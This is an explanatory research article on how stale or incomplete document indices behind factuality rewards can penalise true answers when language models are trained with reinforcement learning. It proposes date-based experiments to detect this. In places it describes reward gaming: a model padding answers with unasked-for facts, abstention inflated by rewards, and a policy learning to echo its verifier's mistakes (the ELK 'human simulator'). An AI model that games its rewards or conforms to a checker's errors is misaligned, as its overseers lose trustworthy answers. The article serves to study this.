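# Using knowledge gaps between a language model and its fact-checker to test whether factuality rewards punish correct answers

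## How a fact-checker's rewards train a language model, and why its errors are informative

Language models often produce false statements that read as smoothly as true ones, a fault researchers call hallucination. One remedy is reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For factual accuracy, the program is usually an automatic fact-checker that searches for relevant documents and compares the answer with them. Models trained this way make fewer false claims. But the reward depends on what the documents contain, and documents go out of date.

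Suppose a city's mayor steps down in March, and that summer a team trains a language model to be more factual. The model has already learned from text written through May, and when asked who the mayor is, it names the successor. The fact-checker's documents date from January and all name the old mayor, so it marks the correct answer wrong. The training update then makes the model slightly less likely to give that answer again.

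The language model in training is called the *policy*, the fact-checker is the *verifier*, and the collection of documents the verifier searches is the *index*. The mayor question ended in a *wrong rejection*, a true answer that the verifier scores as false or unsupported. For most purposes, wrong rejections are a problem to fix. They are also one of the few cases where researchers can see what the rewards have taught the policy, because on most questions a model that has learned to give true answers behaves the same as one that has learned to match its verifier.

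### The training loop

In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) used another model to help write about 4,000 prompts imitating questions that people put to chatbots. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model samples four answers to each prompt. Because sampling involves chance, the answers differ, sometimes only in wording and sometimes in their factual claims. A larger language model splits each answer into separate checkable claims, the system searches Google for evidence, and the larger model judges whether the retrieved passages support each claim. The reward is roughly the share of claims with support, plus a bonus if the answer as a whole is better than the one the original model would have given. Without the bonus, a model can collect reward for facts nobody asked about. In an early experiment, the answer to a question about an immigration lawyer contained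 one line on the lawyer and a long run of correct facts about immigration law. Training then uses the rewards to update the Llama model's parameters, and the process repeats.

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses a shorter procedure. Its verifier reads the whole answer alongside the retrieved passages in one pass, without splitting it into claims, and gives a reward of 1 if it finds no contradiction and 0 otherwise. The source of the passages matters more for the mayor example. Searching the web during training is slow, so the team saved up to ten pages for each prompt beforehand and retrieved passages only from those pages during training. Unlike live search results, the saved pages stay as they were on the day they were collected, however long training lasts and whenever anyone reuses the data.

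Both loops improve factuality on ordinary tests. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues raised the average share of supported claims from 45.0 to 68.1 percent across six benchmarks, counting a preliminary round of supervised training. Chen, Asai and colleagues cut the rate of wrong short answers from 60.6 to 27.6 percent in an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Much of that drop came from *abstention*, answers such as "I don't know", which their reward never penalises. On one of the two question sets, the trained model abstained 55.2 percent of the time. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses both kinds of reward as baselines for its own method, so the approach is in current use.

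### From reward to update

These systems turn rewards into updates with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training on mathematics problems. GRPO compares an answer with the other answers to the same prompt. If the policy samples $n$ answers with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_n$, the *advantage* of answer $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_n)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_n)}$$

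An answer that earns more than the group's mean reward has a positive advantage, and the update raises the probability of every token (a word or piece of a word) in it. An answer that earns less has a negative advantage, and the update lowers the probability of its tokens. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, notes that dividing by the standard deviation makes the advantages larger when nearly all the answers in a group earn the same reward, because the deviation is then small. The algorithm also limits each update by clipping how far it can shift a token's probability and by penalizing drift from a fixed reference copy of the model.

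Suppose the policy samples eight answers to the mayor question, and six name the new mayor while two name the old one. With the January index, the six correct answers get a reward of 0 and the two outdated ones get 1. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of −0.58 and each outdated answer gets +1.73. If an up-to-date index scores the same eight answers, the mean becomes 0.75, the standard deviation stays the same, and the advantages become +0.58 for the correct answers and −1.73 for the outdated ones. The same holds for any group with rewards of 0 and 1, because reversing every verdict turns each $r_i$ into $1 - r_i$, which flips the sign of every advantage without changing its size. On a question like this, a stale index therefore reverses the training signal without weakening it.

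Under this formula, a prompt's rewards also have no effect on the policy when they are all equal. If all eight answers name the new mayor, all eight earn 0, so every reward equals the mean and the numerator is always zero. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sets the advantage to zero in such cases. *OR Else* (2026) gives a version with a small minimum for the denominator, which also makes the advantage zero. A wrong rejection can therefore push directly against a correct answer only while the policy still sometimes answers that question differently, though rewards on other questions might still affect the answer.

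Chen, Kulikov and colleagues subtract the group mean but skip the division. This would give the correct answers −0.25 and the outdated ones +0.75, the same signs as with the division.

### What "supported" means

The practice of splitting a text into claims and checking each against retrieved documents comes largely from Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FACTSCORE*, who designed it to evaluate models and not to train them. They asked chatbots for short biographies, broke each one into "atomic facts" (short statements that carry one piece of information apiece), and counted how many of these Wikipedia supported. For a response $y$ with atomic facts $\mathcal{A}_y$ and a knowledge source $\mathcal{C}$, the score is

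$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}_y|} \sum_{a \in \mathcal{A}_y} \mathbb{1}[a \text{ is supported by } \mathcal{C}]$$

and a model's FActScore is the average over the prompts it does not decline to answer. By this measure the ChatGPT of early 2023 scored 58.3 percent. Human annotators did the first round of checking, at about four dollars a biography, and the team then automated it. Lage and Ostermann (2025), in *OpenFActScore*, who rebuilt the tool with open models, describe the core of the automatic check: the program fetches the five most relevant passages from a stored copy of Wikipedia, places them in front of the atomic fact, and asks a language model "True or False?"

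Min and colleagues deliberately include the source $\mathcal{C}$ in the definition. Their metric measures whether a given source supports a statement, rather than whether the statement matches a single global truth. They assume that support is beyond debate, that every fact has equal weight, and that the source does not contradict itself. None of these assumptions requires the source to be current, so a January index in which every page names the old mayor satisfies all three.

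The paper's own error analysis shows a milder version of the problem. It covered 30 statements by the search-based chatbot PerplexityAI that annotators had marked as unsupported, sorted by cause. In seven of them, the annotators had to read a whole Wikipedia page to reach the verdict, often because the page lacked a fact it should have included if the fact were true. For example, PerplexityAI claimed that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had given money to charities, which his page did not mention. He may never have done so, or no editor may have added it. In another case, Wikipedia itself was inconsistent and wrong.

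This is tolerable in a benchmark, since a reader who knows that the source is Wikipedia can discount the score, and errors in both directions partly cancel in an average. Min and colleagues report that their automatic estimator comes within two percentage points of the human scores but is "not perfect in individual judgments". Training uses the individual judgments, and each one feeds into a reward without a reader to discount it before the model is updated. Chen, Asai and colleagues call their reward a proxy for factual correctness, and Chen, Kulikov and colleagues list as a limitation the risk that training against one verification system biases a model towards that system's quirks.

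### Two rules that earn the same reward

A policy that scores well after training could have learned at least two different rules. One is to give its best estimate of the true answer (the *truth-telling* hypothesis), and the other is to give the answer the verifier will accept (the *conformity* hypothesis). When the verifier is right, both rules produce the same answer and earn the same reward, so only questions the verifier gets wrong can distinguish them.

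The argument predates factuality rewards. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagined an AI that guards a diamond in a vault and answers questions about what is happening inside. Humans train it on cases simple enough for them to label with confidence. This training could produce a "direct translator", which reports what the AI's internal model of the vault contains, or a "human simulator", which predicts what a human would conclude from the camera footage and reports that. The two give the same answers on correctly labelled data. If the humans ever mislabel a case, only the simulator reproduces the mistake, so training favours it.

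Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalized this as theorems in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, replacing the human simulator with an "evaluation simulator" because the evaluator need not be a person. They prove that if the evaluator makes mistakes during training in a pattern the agent can learn, every agent that is optimal under all conditions ends up as the evaluation simulator. They also prove that even if the evaluator makes no mistakes during training, a training method that does not favor one equally capable agent over another may still produce the simulator, as long as the evaluator would err somewhere outside the training conditions.

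These results describe ideal agents, and a language model after one pass through a few thousand prompts is nowhere near optimal under all conditions. It may well learn something in between, or a cruder habit such as abstaining whenever a question concerns recent events. The first theorem is still relevant to the mayor example, because the errors caused by a stale index are very easy to learn. Occasional misreadings of a passage are hard to predict, but a verifier whose index dates from January makes the same kind of error about every office that has since changed hands, so a policy could match it just by answering as of January.

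Wrong rejections push the policy towards conformity when they occur on training questions. The policy isn't updated on held-out test questions, so wrong rejections there only show which rule it is using. An experimenter has to keep these two roles separate.

Friedl and colleagues also separate truthfulness from honesty. An answer is truthful if it matches the world, and honest if it is the one the agent considers most probable. A policy that has never come across the new mayor will honestly name the old one, and the verifier will agree. A researcher can't tell from that answer which rule produced it. The informative cases are those where the policy knows a fact that the index lacks or contradicts.

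### Finding the errors by date

Such cases are generally hard to find. The humans in the vault story cannot list their own mistakes, because they would not make mistakes they could recognise. Such cases are easier to find when the verifier relies on an out-of-date index. The researcher can look up who the mayor is today, and can use the index's date to predict roughly which questions the verifier will get wrong.

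The gap lies between two dates. The *knowledge cutoff* is the date at which a model's training data ends, as reported by its developer. For example, Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives January 2026 as the cutoff for the company's model Claude Fable 5, which was released on 9 June 2026, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* page. The *snapshot date* is the date on which the index stopped being updated. Li and colleagues checked claims against a local copy of Wikipedia labelled "Wiki20250716", so their snapshot date is 16 July 2025. They used this copy to build the materials for their reward before training, so the same date applies to the reward even though the training loop never searches the index. A policy with the January 2026 cutoff and an index with the July 2025 snapshot date would leave a gap of about half a year, with events that may be in the policy's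 training data but cannot be in the verifier's index.

The gap makes possible a *natural experiment*, a comparison in which events outside the researcher's control decide which cases are affected. The January index includes a mayor who took office in December but not one who took office in March, and no researcher chose which cities would be in each group. If training lowers the policy's accuracy on the March mayors but not on the December mayors, the stale index is the obvious explanation, but the difference in recency could also be responsible. Text about the March mayors had less time to accumulate before the policy's cutoff, so the policy may have known them less firmly from the start, and any kind of training could erode weaker knowledge. A researcher can avoid this problem by creating the gap deliberately, deleting the pages that name some of the December mayors and keeping the rest,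 a procedure called *corpus ablation*.

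## What the verifier says when its documents are out of date or missing

Deleting a page from the index does not always have the same effect as letting it go out of date. A January page that names the old mayor is evidence against an answer that names the new one. If a researcher deletes every page about the mayor's office, the verifier has no evidence for or against any answer, and the outcome depends on how its designers chose to treat missing evidence. One published reward would give no credit for any answer to the mayor question, while another would give credit for every answer.

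### Three kinds of gap

- A *replaced fact* is a fact whose answer changed after the snapshot date. The index still supports the *stale answer*, the one that was true at the snapshot date and is false now. Since a city has only one mayor at a time, the documents that support the old mayor also contradict the new one.
- A *new fact* arose after the snapshot date without taking the place of an earlier one. If the city announces in April that it will build a bridge, the name of the bridge's architect is a new fact for a January index. No passage in the index supports the name and none contradicts it.
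- A *deleted document* creates a gap without any change in the world. The fact was true at the snapshot date and still is, but a researcher has removed the pages that state it. If nothing else in the index bears on the question, the verifier has no evidence, as with a new fact. If an older page survives, such as a council page from two years ago that names the previous mayor, the verifier has evidence against the true answer, as with a replaced fact.

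To tell which description fits a question, a researcher has to check the passages the verifier retrieves for it as well as the date. Suppose the city awards a book prize every May. This year's winner is a new fact for the January index, but the index has a page about last year's winner, and a verifier that overlooks the year will treat that page as a contradiction. The opposite can happen with a replaced fact. A January page that names the old mayor is compatible with there being a new mayor in June, so a verifier that takes dates into account might find no contradiction.

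### Closed-world and open-world verification

Logicians worked out two ways of treating missing evidence long before language models existed. Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *When Verification Fails*, write them out for checking scientific claims. Let $E$ be the evidence and $\mathcal{C}(c)$ the set of separate things that a claim $c$ asserts, which they call constraints. The symbol $\models$ means "entails". Under the *closed-world assumption* (CWA), the verifier accepts a claim only if the evidence supports everything the claim asserts:

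$$\text{CWA accepts } c \iff \text{for every } a\in\mathcal{C}(c) \text{ some part } S\subseteq E \text{ gives } S\models a$$

Under the *open-world assumption* (OWA), the verifier rejects a claim only if some part of the evidence entails that it is false:

$$\text{OWA rejects } c \iff \text{some part } S\subseteq E \text{ gives } S\models\neg c$$

Evidence that has no bearing on a claim entails neither the claim nor its negation, so closed-world verification rejects the claim and open-world verification accepts it, whether or not it is true. If the evidence contradicts the claim, as the January pages contradict the claim about the new mayor, both reject it. The choice of assumption therefore determines whether a true answer is accepted when the fact is new, but not when it replaces a fact that the documents still state.

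A reward based on closed-world verification uses a *support rule*, which gives credit only for claims that the retrieved documents support. A reward based on open-world verification uses a *contradiction rule*, which gives credit unless the documents contradict the answer.

An abstention such as "I don't know" passes both tests because it makes no claim about the mayor to check. Its reward therefore depends on how the designers turn verdicts into numbers, and their choices range from full marks to a penalty.

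A checker can also record missing evidence separately from contradicting evidence. In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had language models write about 1.3 million encyclopedia articles from memory, then checked claims from samples of them. Their checker labels a claim "supported" if the evidence backs it, "refuted" if the evidence contradicts it, and "insufficient" if the evidence does not settle it. They chose three labels because with only two, contradicted claims and claims with no evidence would share a label.

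Saeed and Razniewski checked claims by OpenAI's gpt-5-mini on subjects that have a Wikipedia article, and found 68.4 percent supported, 1.2 percent refuted and 30.5 percent insufficient. A rule that accepts only supported claims would reject nearly a third of them, while a rule that rejects only refuted claims would reject about one in eighty. The model chose new subjects by following links from its earlier articles. As it moved further from its starting point, the insufficient share rose from 4 to 43 percent, while the refuted share never went above 2 percent. Saeed and Razniewski conclude that the model was not asserting more falsehoods about obscure subjects, and that the checker lacked evidence. The figures don't establish this, because an article with little detail contradicts few false claims, just as it supports few true ones.

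The checker's labels are least certain when it has to distinguish claims its documents contradict from claims they don't address. A human annotator reviewed 99 claims checked against Wikipedia, 33 from each label, and judged only 24 refuted, compared with the checker's 33. Some of the extra refutations probably came from passages that did not address the claim. A contradiction rule that relies on such a checker would sometimes reject a new fact it should let through.

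### Real verifiers fall between the two rules

Liu and colleagues tested how closely language models follow either formula. They gave Gemini 3.0 Flash the same kind of checking task under five conditions: open-world and closed-world instructions, each with and without an extra step that lists every constraint, and a baseline with no such guidance. The model became gradually stricter as the instructions moved from open-world to closed-world, and the baseline fell between the two. A few sentences in the verifier's prompt can therefore change how often it accepts a new fact. A researcher who wants to know which rule a verifier follows has to test it on claims that its documents don't mention, because the formula in a paper describes only the intended rule.

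Verifiers also reject true claims even when they have the right evidence. On claims about scientific charts, GPT-5.4 correctly rejected 92.5 percent of the ordinary false ones but accepted only 55.9 percent of the true ones. On clinical trial reports, it accepted 80.2 percent of the true claims. These wrong rejections are unrelated to the age of an index and would occur in any training run that used such a verifier.

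In the same experiments, many models checked the most prominent part of a claim and accepted the rest along with it, a shortcut that can hide a knowledge gap. Gemini 3.0 Flash rejected 87.3 percent of false chart claims when the error was in the most prominent part, but only 60.6 percent when it was in a less prominent part, such as a relationship between two trends. A verifier whose documents all name the old mayor might therefore accept an answer that mentions the new one in passing, in a sentence mainly about the city's budget. Short questions with a single fact in the answer avoid this problem.

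### A support rule in use

*Learning to Reason for Factuality* uses a support rule. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues count claims with VeriScore, an automatic checking tool, and compute the reward of a correctly formatted answer $y$ as

$$R(y) = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu\,\mathbb{1}[y \succ y_{\text{ref}}]$$

where $F$ is the number of supported claims and $T$ the total number of claims. The second term rewards detail, and the third is the bonus for an answer that a judge prefers to the original model's. Their main model uses $\lambda = 0$ and $\mu = 0.1$.

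For an answer with a single claim, such as the name of the mayor, the first term is 1/2 if the documents support the claim and 0 if they contradict it or don't mention it. An abstention also earns 0 because it contains no claims.

A wrong rejection lowers the reward less in a long answer. Suppose a profile of the city contains nine supported claims and could also name the mayor. Naming the old mayor earns 10/11, or 0.909. Leaving the mayor out earns 9/10, or 0.900. Naming the new mayor earns 9/11, or 0.818. Compared with naming the new mayor, leaving the mayor out gains nine-tenths as much reward as naming the old one. On long answers, then, this reward may encourage omission almost as much as outdated statements.

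The 0.1 bonus could even restore the right order, because it is slightly larger than the 0.091 penalty for naming the new mayor. The original model awards the bonus by first writing its own answer and then comparing, without looking at any documents. If its training covered the new mayor, it may favor the profile that names them. But it judges general quality, so a researcher can't count on this.

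### A contradiction rule in use

The binary reward of Chen, Asai and colleagues follows a contradiction rule, under which their prompt allows a 0 "ONLY if you find a clear, factual contradiction". An answer can leave things out, or include information the documents lack, and still get a 1. The prompt has fields for the search results, the user's question and the policy's answer, but none for the date of the pages or of the question. It therefore gives a verifier reading ten January pages about the old mayor no particular sign that they are out of date.

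The paper describes a correct answer as one that the evidence fully supports, which is a closed-world standard, but the reward tests only for contradictions. This simplification is reasonable for most questions, because the system retrieves pages chosen for their relevance, and a false answer about a well-documented subject will usually contradict one of them. The two standards give different results for new facts and after documents are deleted.

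Because the reward is all or nothing, a single replaced fact can lower it much more than under VeriScore. The ten-claim profile of the city gets 0 if it names the new mayor, but 1 if it names the old mayor or leaves the mayor out. An abstention also gets 1, because the designers wanted the policy to express uncertainty when it would otherwise answer wrongly.

They also tried a version that rewards each answer for the share of its claims that the documents do not contradict. They point out that irrelevant documents then give every answer the same reward, so failed retrieval adds less noise. The same holds when a fact is so new that even a perfect search finds nothing relevant.

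### What each answer earns

The table gives the reward for a one-claim answer, assuming the verifier applies its rule without error. The reward is the first term of the VeriScore-based reward under the support rule and the binary reward under the contradiction rule. An invention is a made-up name that appears in no document. For deleted documents, the "stale or older" column refers to the previous holder of the office.

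| Situation | Reward rule | True answer | Stale or older answer | Invention | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete, current index | Support | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Complete, current index | Contradiction | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Replaced fact | Support | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Replaced fact | Contradiction | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| New fact | Support | 0 | none exists | 0 | 0 |
| New fact | Contradiction | 1 | none exists | 1 | 1 |
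| Deleted document, nothing else on the subject | Support | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Deleted document, nothing else on the subject | Contradiction | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Deleted document, older document remains | Support | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Deleted document, older document remains | Contradiction | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

When a newer fact has replaced the one in the index, both rules score the stale answer above the true one. When the index has no evidence, the support rule rejects every answer and the contradiction rule accepts every answer, so neither distinguishes a true answer from an invented one. Equal rewards cancel out in GRPO, so a new fact alone would not push the policy in any direction. To see a reward favor a false answer over the true one, a researcher needs either a replaced fact or a deletion that leaves an older document in place.

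The abstention column matters for replaced facts. Under the contradiction rule, a policy can avoid the penalty for naming the new mayor by declining to answer, which earns as much as naming the old one. Under the support rule, declining earns no more than naming the new mayor, and only naming the old one is rewarded. Two experiments with the same index and questions could therefore produce different behaviour because of the reward rule alone.

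### Rewards that mark the final answer separately

Some systems use their documents for only part of the reward. Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *KnowRL*, train models that write out their reasoning before answering. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, marks the final answer, which earns 2 points if correct and −1 if it is wrong or a refusal. A valid format adds another point. The system also splits the reasoning into atomic facts and compares them with Wikipedia articles, which gives

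$$R_{\text{fact}} = \min\left(\frac{N_{\text{supported}}}{15},\ 1\right)$$

where $N_{\text{supported}}$ is the number of facts with support. This amount counts only when the final answer is wrong, so that a policy gets some credit for sound reasoning that missed its target. A correct answer in the right format earns 3 points in total, and a wrong one earns between 0 and 1.

A stale index can do little damage when it affects only the check on the reasoning. If the reasoning names the new mayor and Wikipedia names the old one, the policy loses at most a fifteenth of a point, and it loses nothing if its final answer counts as correct. But if the verdict on the final answer is outdated, the policy loses at least 2 points.

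Fan, Hao and colleagues (2026) retrained KnowRL as a baseline in *Beyond Math and Code*, and they describe its reward differently, with 1 point for a refusal instead of −1. In that version, a policy that is unsure who the mayor is does better by refusing than by guessing wrongly. The two descriptions probably belong to different versions of the method, and anyone who reuses it to study abstention will have to choose between them.

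Their own method, CorVer, counts words instead of reading documents. A small model extracts the subject and object of each sentence, and the system counts how often the words of both appear near each other in a copy of Wikipedia. The sentence's reward is −0.2 if the count is zero, −0.1 if it is 1 to 4, 0 if it is 5 to 19, and 0.1 if it is 20 or more. The reward is also 0 if the system can't form a usable query, so CorVer penalises a search that found nothing but not a search it couldn't run.

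Fan and colleagues checked 700 sentences by hand to see whether those with higher counts were more often correct. Of the sentences with a count of zero, 24 percent were correct, compared with 81 percent of those with a count of at least 20. The counts are informative on average, but about a quarter of the sentences that get the largest penalty are true.

For replaced facts, the score depends largely on who the new mayor is. The query leaves out the relation between the two names, so a new mayor who spent ten years on the city council may appear near the city's name more than twenty times and get the same 0.1 as the old one. A newcomer to the city would have a count of zero and get −0.2. In one of the paper's examples, a trained model wrote that Philipp Mehldau was governor of Pennsylvania in 1975. The name was invented, and the count of zero correctly led to a penalty, but a real governor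 who took office after the snapshot could get the same score.

These amounts are small compared with the rest of CorVer's reward, which gives 2 points if the final answer matches an answer key and −1 if it is wrong, empty or a refusal. The answer key may also be out of date, because Fan and colleagues take their training questions from NQ-Open (2019) and WebQuestions (2013). If an answer has changed since then, the reward may penalize the new answer even when the copy of Wikipedia supports it, and updating the index would not fix this.

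### A reward without retrieval during training

Li and colleagues designed their method, KLCF, to avoid searching during training. It scores the policy against what the base model, the model before this training, could already state. For each question, they sample eight answers from the base model, extract the claims and check each one against ten documents from their Wikipedia index. They put the supported claims on a checklist for that question. They also use the supported and refuted claims to train a small truthfulness model to score a claim between 0 and 1 without documents. They leave claims without enough evidence out of both the checklist and the training data.

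During training, a program marks each checklist item as consistent with the policy's answer, contradictory to it, or missing from it. Two of the rewards are

$$R_{\text{recall}} = \frac{N_{\text{consistent}}}{N_{\text{consistent}} + N_{\text{contradictory}} + N_{\text{missing}}}, \qquad R_{\text{precision}} = \frac{N_{\text{consistent}}}{N_{\text{consistent}} + N_{\text{contradictory}}}$$

with the precision reward set to 0 when its denominator is 0. A third reward averages the truthfulness model's scores over the claims in the answer.

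Li and colleagues describe these signals as coming from the base model's internal knowledge. The base model did produce all the claims, but the index determines which count as true. Suppose the base model names the new mayor in five of its eight answers and the old mayor in three. If the index is stale, the old mayor goes onto the checklist and the new mayor becomes an example of a false claim. When the policy later names the new mayor, that checklist item counts as a contradiction and adds nothing to either reward, and the truthfulness model has learned to score the claim low. The reversal is the same as in the table, although no retrieval happens during training.

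Claims about new facts, by contrast, drop out with the others that lack evidence, so they never appear on the checklist or among the truthfulness model's examples. If the policy states a new fact anyway, the truthfulness model has to extrapolate from its other examples. This seems a better response to missing evidence than rejecting or accepting every such claim, but it doesn't protect against evidence that is out of date. A deletion experiment would have to remove documents before the checklist is built, because removing them afterwards would change nothing.

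### The dates and coverage of the evidence

To use any of these systems for a natural experiment, a researcher has to know the date of its evidence. Only the KnowRL and KLCF papers date the documents behind the reward. KnowRL uses the English Wikipedia of 1 November 2023, with 6.4 million entries, and KLCF uses the copy from July 2025. Fan and colleagues describe CorVer's source as "a fixed Wikipedia snapshot" but don't date it. They date the copy used in one of their evaluations to 1 April 2023, but they keep that copy separate from the index behind the reward, so the date may not apply to the index.

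Chen, Kulikov and colleagues search Google during training, so their evidence is about as recent as the training run and usually more recent than anything in the policy's training data. When a fact has changed, the verifier is therefore more likely to correctly reject an outdated answer than to wrongly reject a current one. To produce the second case, a researcher would have to replace the live search with a frozen index. The paper's main text doesn't give the dates of the searches or the share of claims for which the search found nothing useful.

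The saved pages of Chen, Asai and colleagues are already frozen, but the paper doesn't report when they collected them. The team discarded any prompt with fewer than three pages. The prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's models, and the team found pages by using the reference response to each prompt as the search query. If a reference response names the old mayor, the search will tend to return pages about the old mayor, however recently the team ran it. The pages' content may therefore be older than their collection date suggests.

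For evaluation, Saeed and Razniewski warn more explicitly that a claim without evidence between January and March 2026, when they ran everything, may later become verifiable or refutable. They also measured coverage in a random sample of 1,000 articles by gpt-5-mini. Of these, 433 were about subjects with no Wikipedia article, and a search of 133 selected websites found usable evidence for 311 of those 433.

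KnowRL's coverage is high by construction, because it kept a question only if the main entity matched the title of a Wikipedia article. This excludes most new facts before training starts. KnowRL also instructed the filtering model to reject questions with words such as "now", "current" or "latest". The prompt gives "Who is in charge of Libya now?" as an example to reject, but it accepts a question about who a living historian's wife is, which can also change. This kind of filter removes the most obvious replaced facts but leaves others unmarked in the training set.

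## Building a test set from facts that postdate the snapshot

Training questions rarely come with a record of when their answers last changed. To find wrong rejections by date, a researcher has to build a separate set of questions, which takes seven steps:

1. Choose the snapshot date, and build an index that contains nothing later.
2. Take two dated versions of a source, one from the snapshot date and one from near the policy's knowledge cutoff, and list the differences.
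3. Keep the differences that reflect a change in the world, and sort them into replaced facts and new facts.
4. Write a short question for each, with a single fact as the answer.
5. Confirm the new answer in a second source.
6. Run each question through the old index and record which answer the retrieved passages support.
7. Add matched facts that could have changed in the same period but did not.

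For the mayor example, this gives a list of cities where the mayor changed after January, with both mayors' names and the handover date, and a list of similar cities where the mayor stayed. The lists don't show whether the policy knows the new names, so that needs a separate test.

### Freezing the evidence at a date

Limiting a live web search to pages from before January does not reliably keep out later information. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested date filters in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, using 393 resolved forecasting questions with the day each question opened as the cutoff. They had a language model check the pages for later information, and its ratings exactly matched those of human annotators on 76 percent of a sample. A third of the roughly 39,000 pages that Google returned contained information from after the cutoff. At least one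 page gave away the answer for 41 percent of the questions with Google's date filter and 55 percent with DuckDuckGo's.

The leaks had several causes. A database of missile launches, first published in 2017, listed launches through 2023 because its owners kept updating it. A 2016 article appeared beside a box of related stories, one from December 2023. Another page was marked as last updated in 2020 but mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023. In the mayor example, one such page could lead the verifier to accept the new mayor, so the question would no longer produce a wrong rejection.

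In *OpenFC*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) train a small model to check claims by searching the web. They use a stricter rule, blocking any page that was published after the claim or whose publication date the system can't determine. The same rule could make a live search work like a January index, but it would also discard a lot of good evidence.

*No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* (Lu and Setiawan, 2026) shows how much evidence can be lost when each piece must be dated. Lu and Setiawan tried to build a *point-in-time view*, which contains only the evidence available when each claim was made, from AVeriTeC, a benchmark of real claims with web pages as evidence. Of 5,565 pieces of evidence, 40 percent had a trustworthy date in the page or its web address. Another 40 percent had only the date on which a web archive saved a copy, and 19 percent had no date at all. An archive copy from before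 the claim proves that the page already existed. Lu and Setiawan dropped pages whose only date was a later archive copy, because those pages could have been published after the claim.

Only 1,078 (45 percent) of the 2,385 training claims labelled simply true or false kept any evidence. The actual share is probably higher, since some of the dropped pages may have been old enough to keep. But a verifier limited to the remaining evidence has none for more than half of the claims, and under a support rule it would reject every answer to them, whether or not the fact had changed.

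The same problem affects comparisons of accuracy. A Qwen3-14B model judged 78.2 percent of claims correctly with the point-in-time evidence and 84.4 percent with all the evidence. The gap was 9.0 points for claims left with no point-in-time evidence and 3.1 points for the rest. Missing pages therefore account for much of the apparent effect of later evidence.

A page can contain newer content even when its publication date is correct. V, Prabhu and Anand (2025), in *A Benchmark for Open-Domain Numerical Fact-Checking Enhanced by Claim Decomposition*, used a search engine's date filter to exclude later evidence. Lu and Setiawan found that only 4.1 percent of the collected evidence postdates its claim. However, they took most of the dates from web addresses and search snippets, which would not reveal later updates to an older page like the missile database.

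A page's collection date is also a poor guide, since the text may be much older. *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA* (2026) reports that, in tests on pairs of Wikipedia revisions, changing only the assigned collection dates was enough to redirect answers. An index should therefore record when the text last changed.

Wikipedia makes it easy to find facts that postdate a snapshot, because it keeps timestamped revisions of its pages. *EMERGE* (2025) uses the revision logs of Wikipedia and its companion database, Wikidata, to reconstruct snapshots for 1 January of each year from 2019 to 2025. A researcher can do the same for any snapshot date.

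### Comparing two versions of Wikidata

Wikidata is a fact database that anyone can edit. It stores each fact as a *triple* of subject, relation and object, such as (USA, head of government, Joe Biden), often with the dates between which the fact was true. This structure lets a program find changes without reading prose.

Ammar Khodja, Béchet and colleagues (2024) built *WikiFactDiff* by comparing snapshots of Wikidata from 4 January 2021 and 27 February 2023. They wanted realistic material for testing methods that edit facts inside a language model, and chose the first date so that the new facts would not already be in the Pile, a text collection used to train many open models of the time. Comparing snapshots works equally well for finding gaps in an index.

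Their program first removes triples that would add noise, such as those that Wikidata marks as deprecated and those about subjects without a Wikipedia article. It then groups the rest by subject and relation, so that all the clubs of one footballer stay together. A list of rules, based largely on the start and end dates, gives each triple a label:

- *New* means that the fact became true between the two dates.
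- *Obsolete* means that the fact was true at the first date and no longer true at the second.
- *Static* means that the fact did not change.

Some relations, such as head of state, can have only one value at a time. For these, a new value can make the old one obsolete even if no editor recorded an end date. The program discards a whole group if the rules can't classify one of its triples or if nothing in the group changed.

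This leaves 327,688 updates, each covering one subject and one relation. They fall into five named types and a remainder. The last column of the table shows how someone with an index from the earlier date could use each type.

| Type | Labels in the group | Example | Updates | Use with the old index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReplaceObject | One new, one obsolete | Joe Biden succeeds Donald Trump | 32,875 | Replaced fact |
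| Archive | All obsolete | A player leaves a team | 2,798 | Stale answer without a successor |
| AddObject | At least one new and one static | A team gains a member | 1,533 | Usually a new fact |
| AddRelation | All new, existing subject | A person's date of death | 155,105 | New fact, if the old index lacks it |
| AddEntity | All new, new subject | ChatGPT's launch date | 132,857 | New fact |
| Other | Remaining cases | Various | 2,520 | Depends on the case |

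Almost nine in ten updates are AddRelation or AddEntity, so the set mainly provides new facts. AddRelation updates need the most checking. Ammar Khodja and colleagues warn that Wikidata may have lacked the information in 2021, such as the population of a little-known village. The fact would then be older than the snapshot, and a page in the index might already contain it.

One update in ten replaces a fact, which can make a reward favor a false answer over the true one. To make a smaller set of these replacements, Ammar Khodja and colleagues kept only one in fourteen of those about population, which cut the total from 32,875 to 10,412. This implies that about 24,000 of the original replacements, almost three-quarters, concerned population. Population figures make poor test questions because a verifier might accept either the old or the new number as close enough. Japan's, for example, went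 from 125.96 to 125.44 million.

Excluding population figures leaves about 8,700 replacements over almost 26 months. At the same rate, a six-month gap would yield roughly 2,000 before any further checks.

Selecting by the labels of individual triples is safer than selecting by type, because the type names can also hide useful cases. Cristiano Ronaldo's group has one triple of each label, since he still plays for Portugal, has left Juventus and has joined Al-Nassr. A question about his club tests a replaced fact, but the group as a whole doesn't fit the definition of ReplaceObject.

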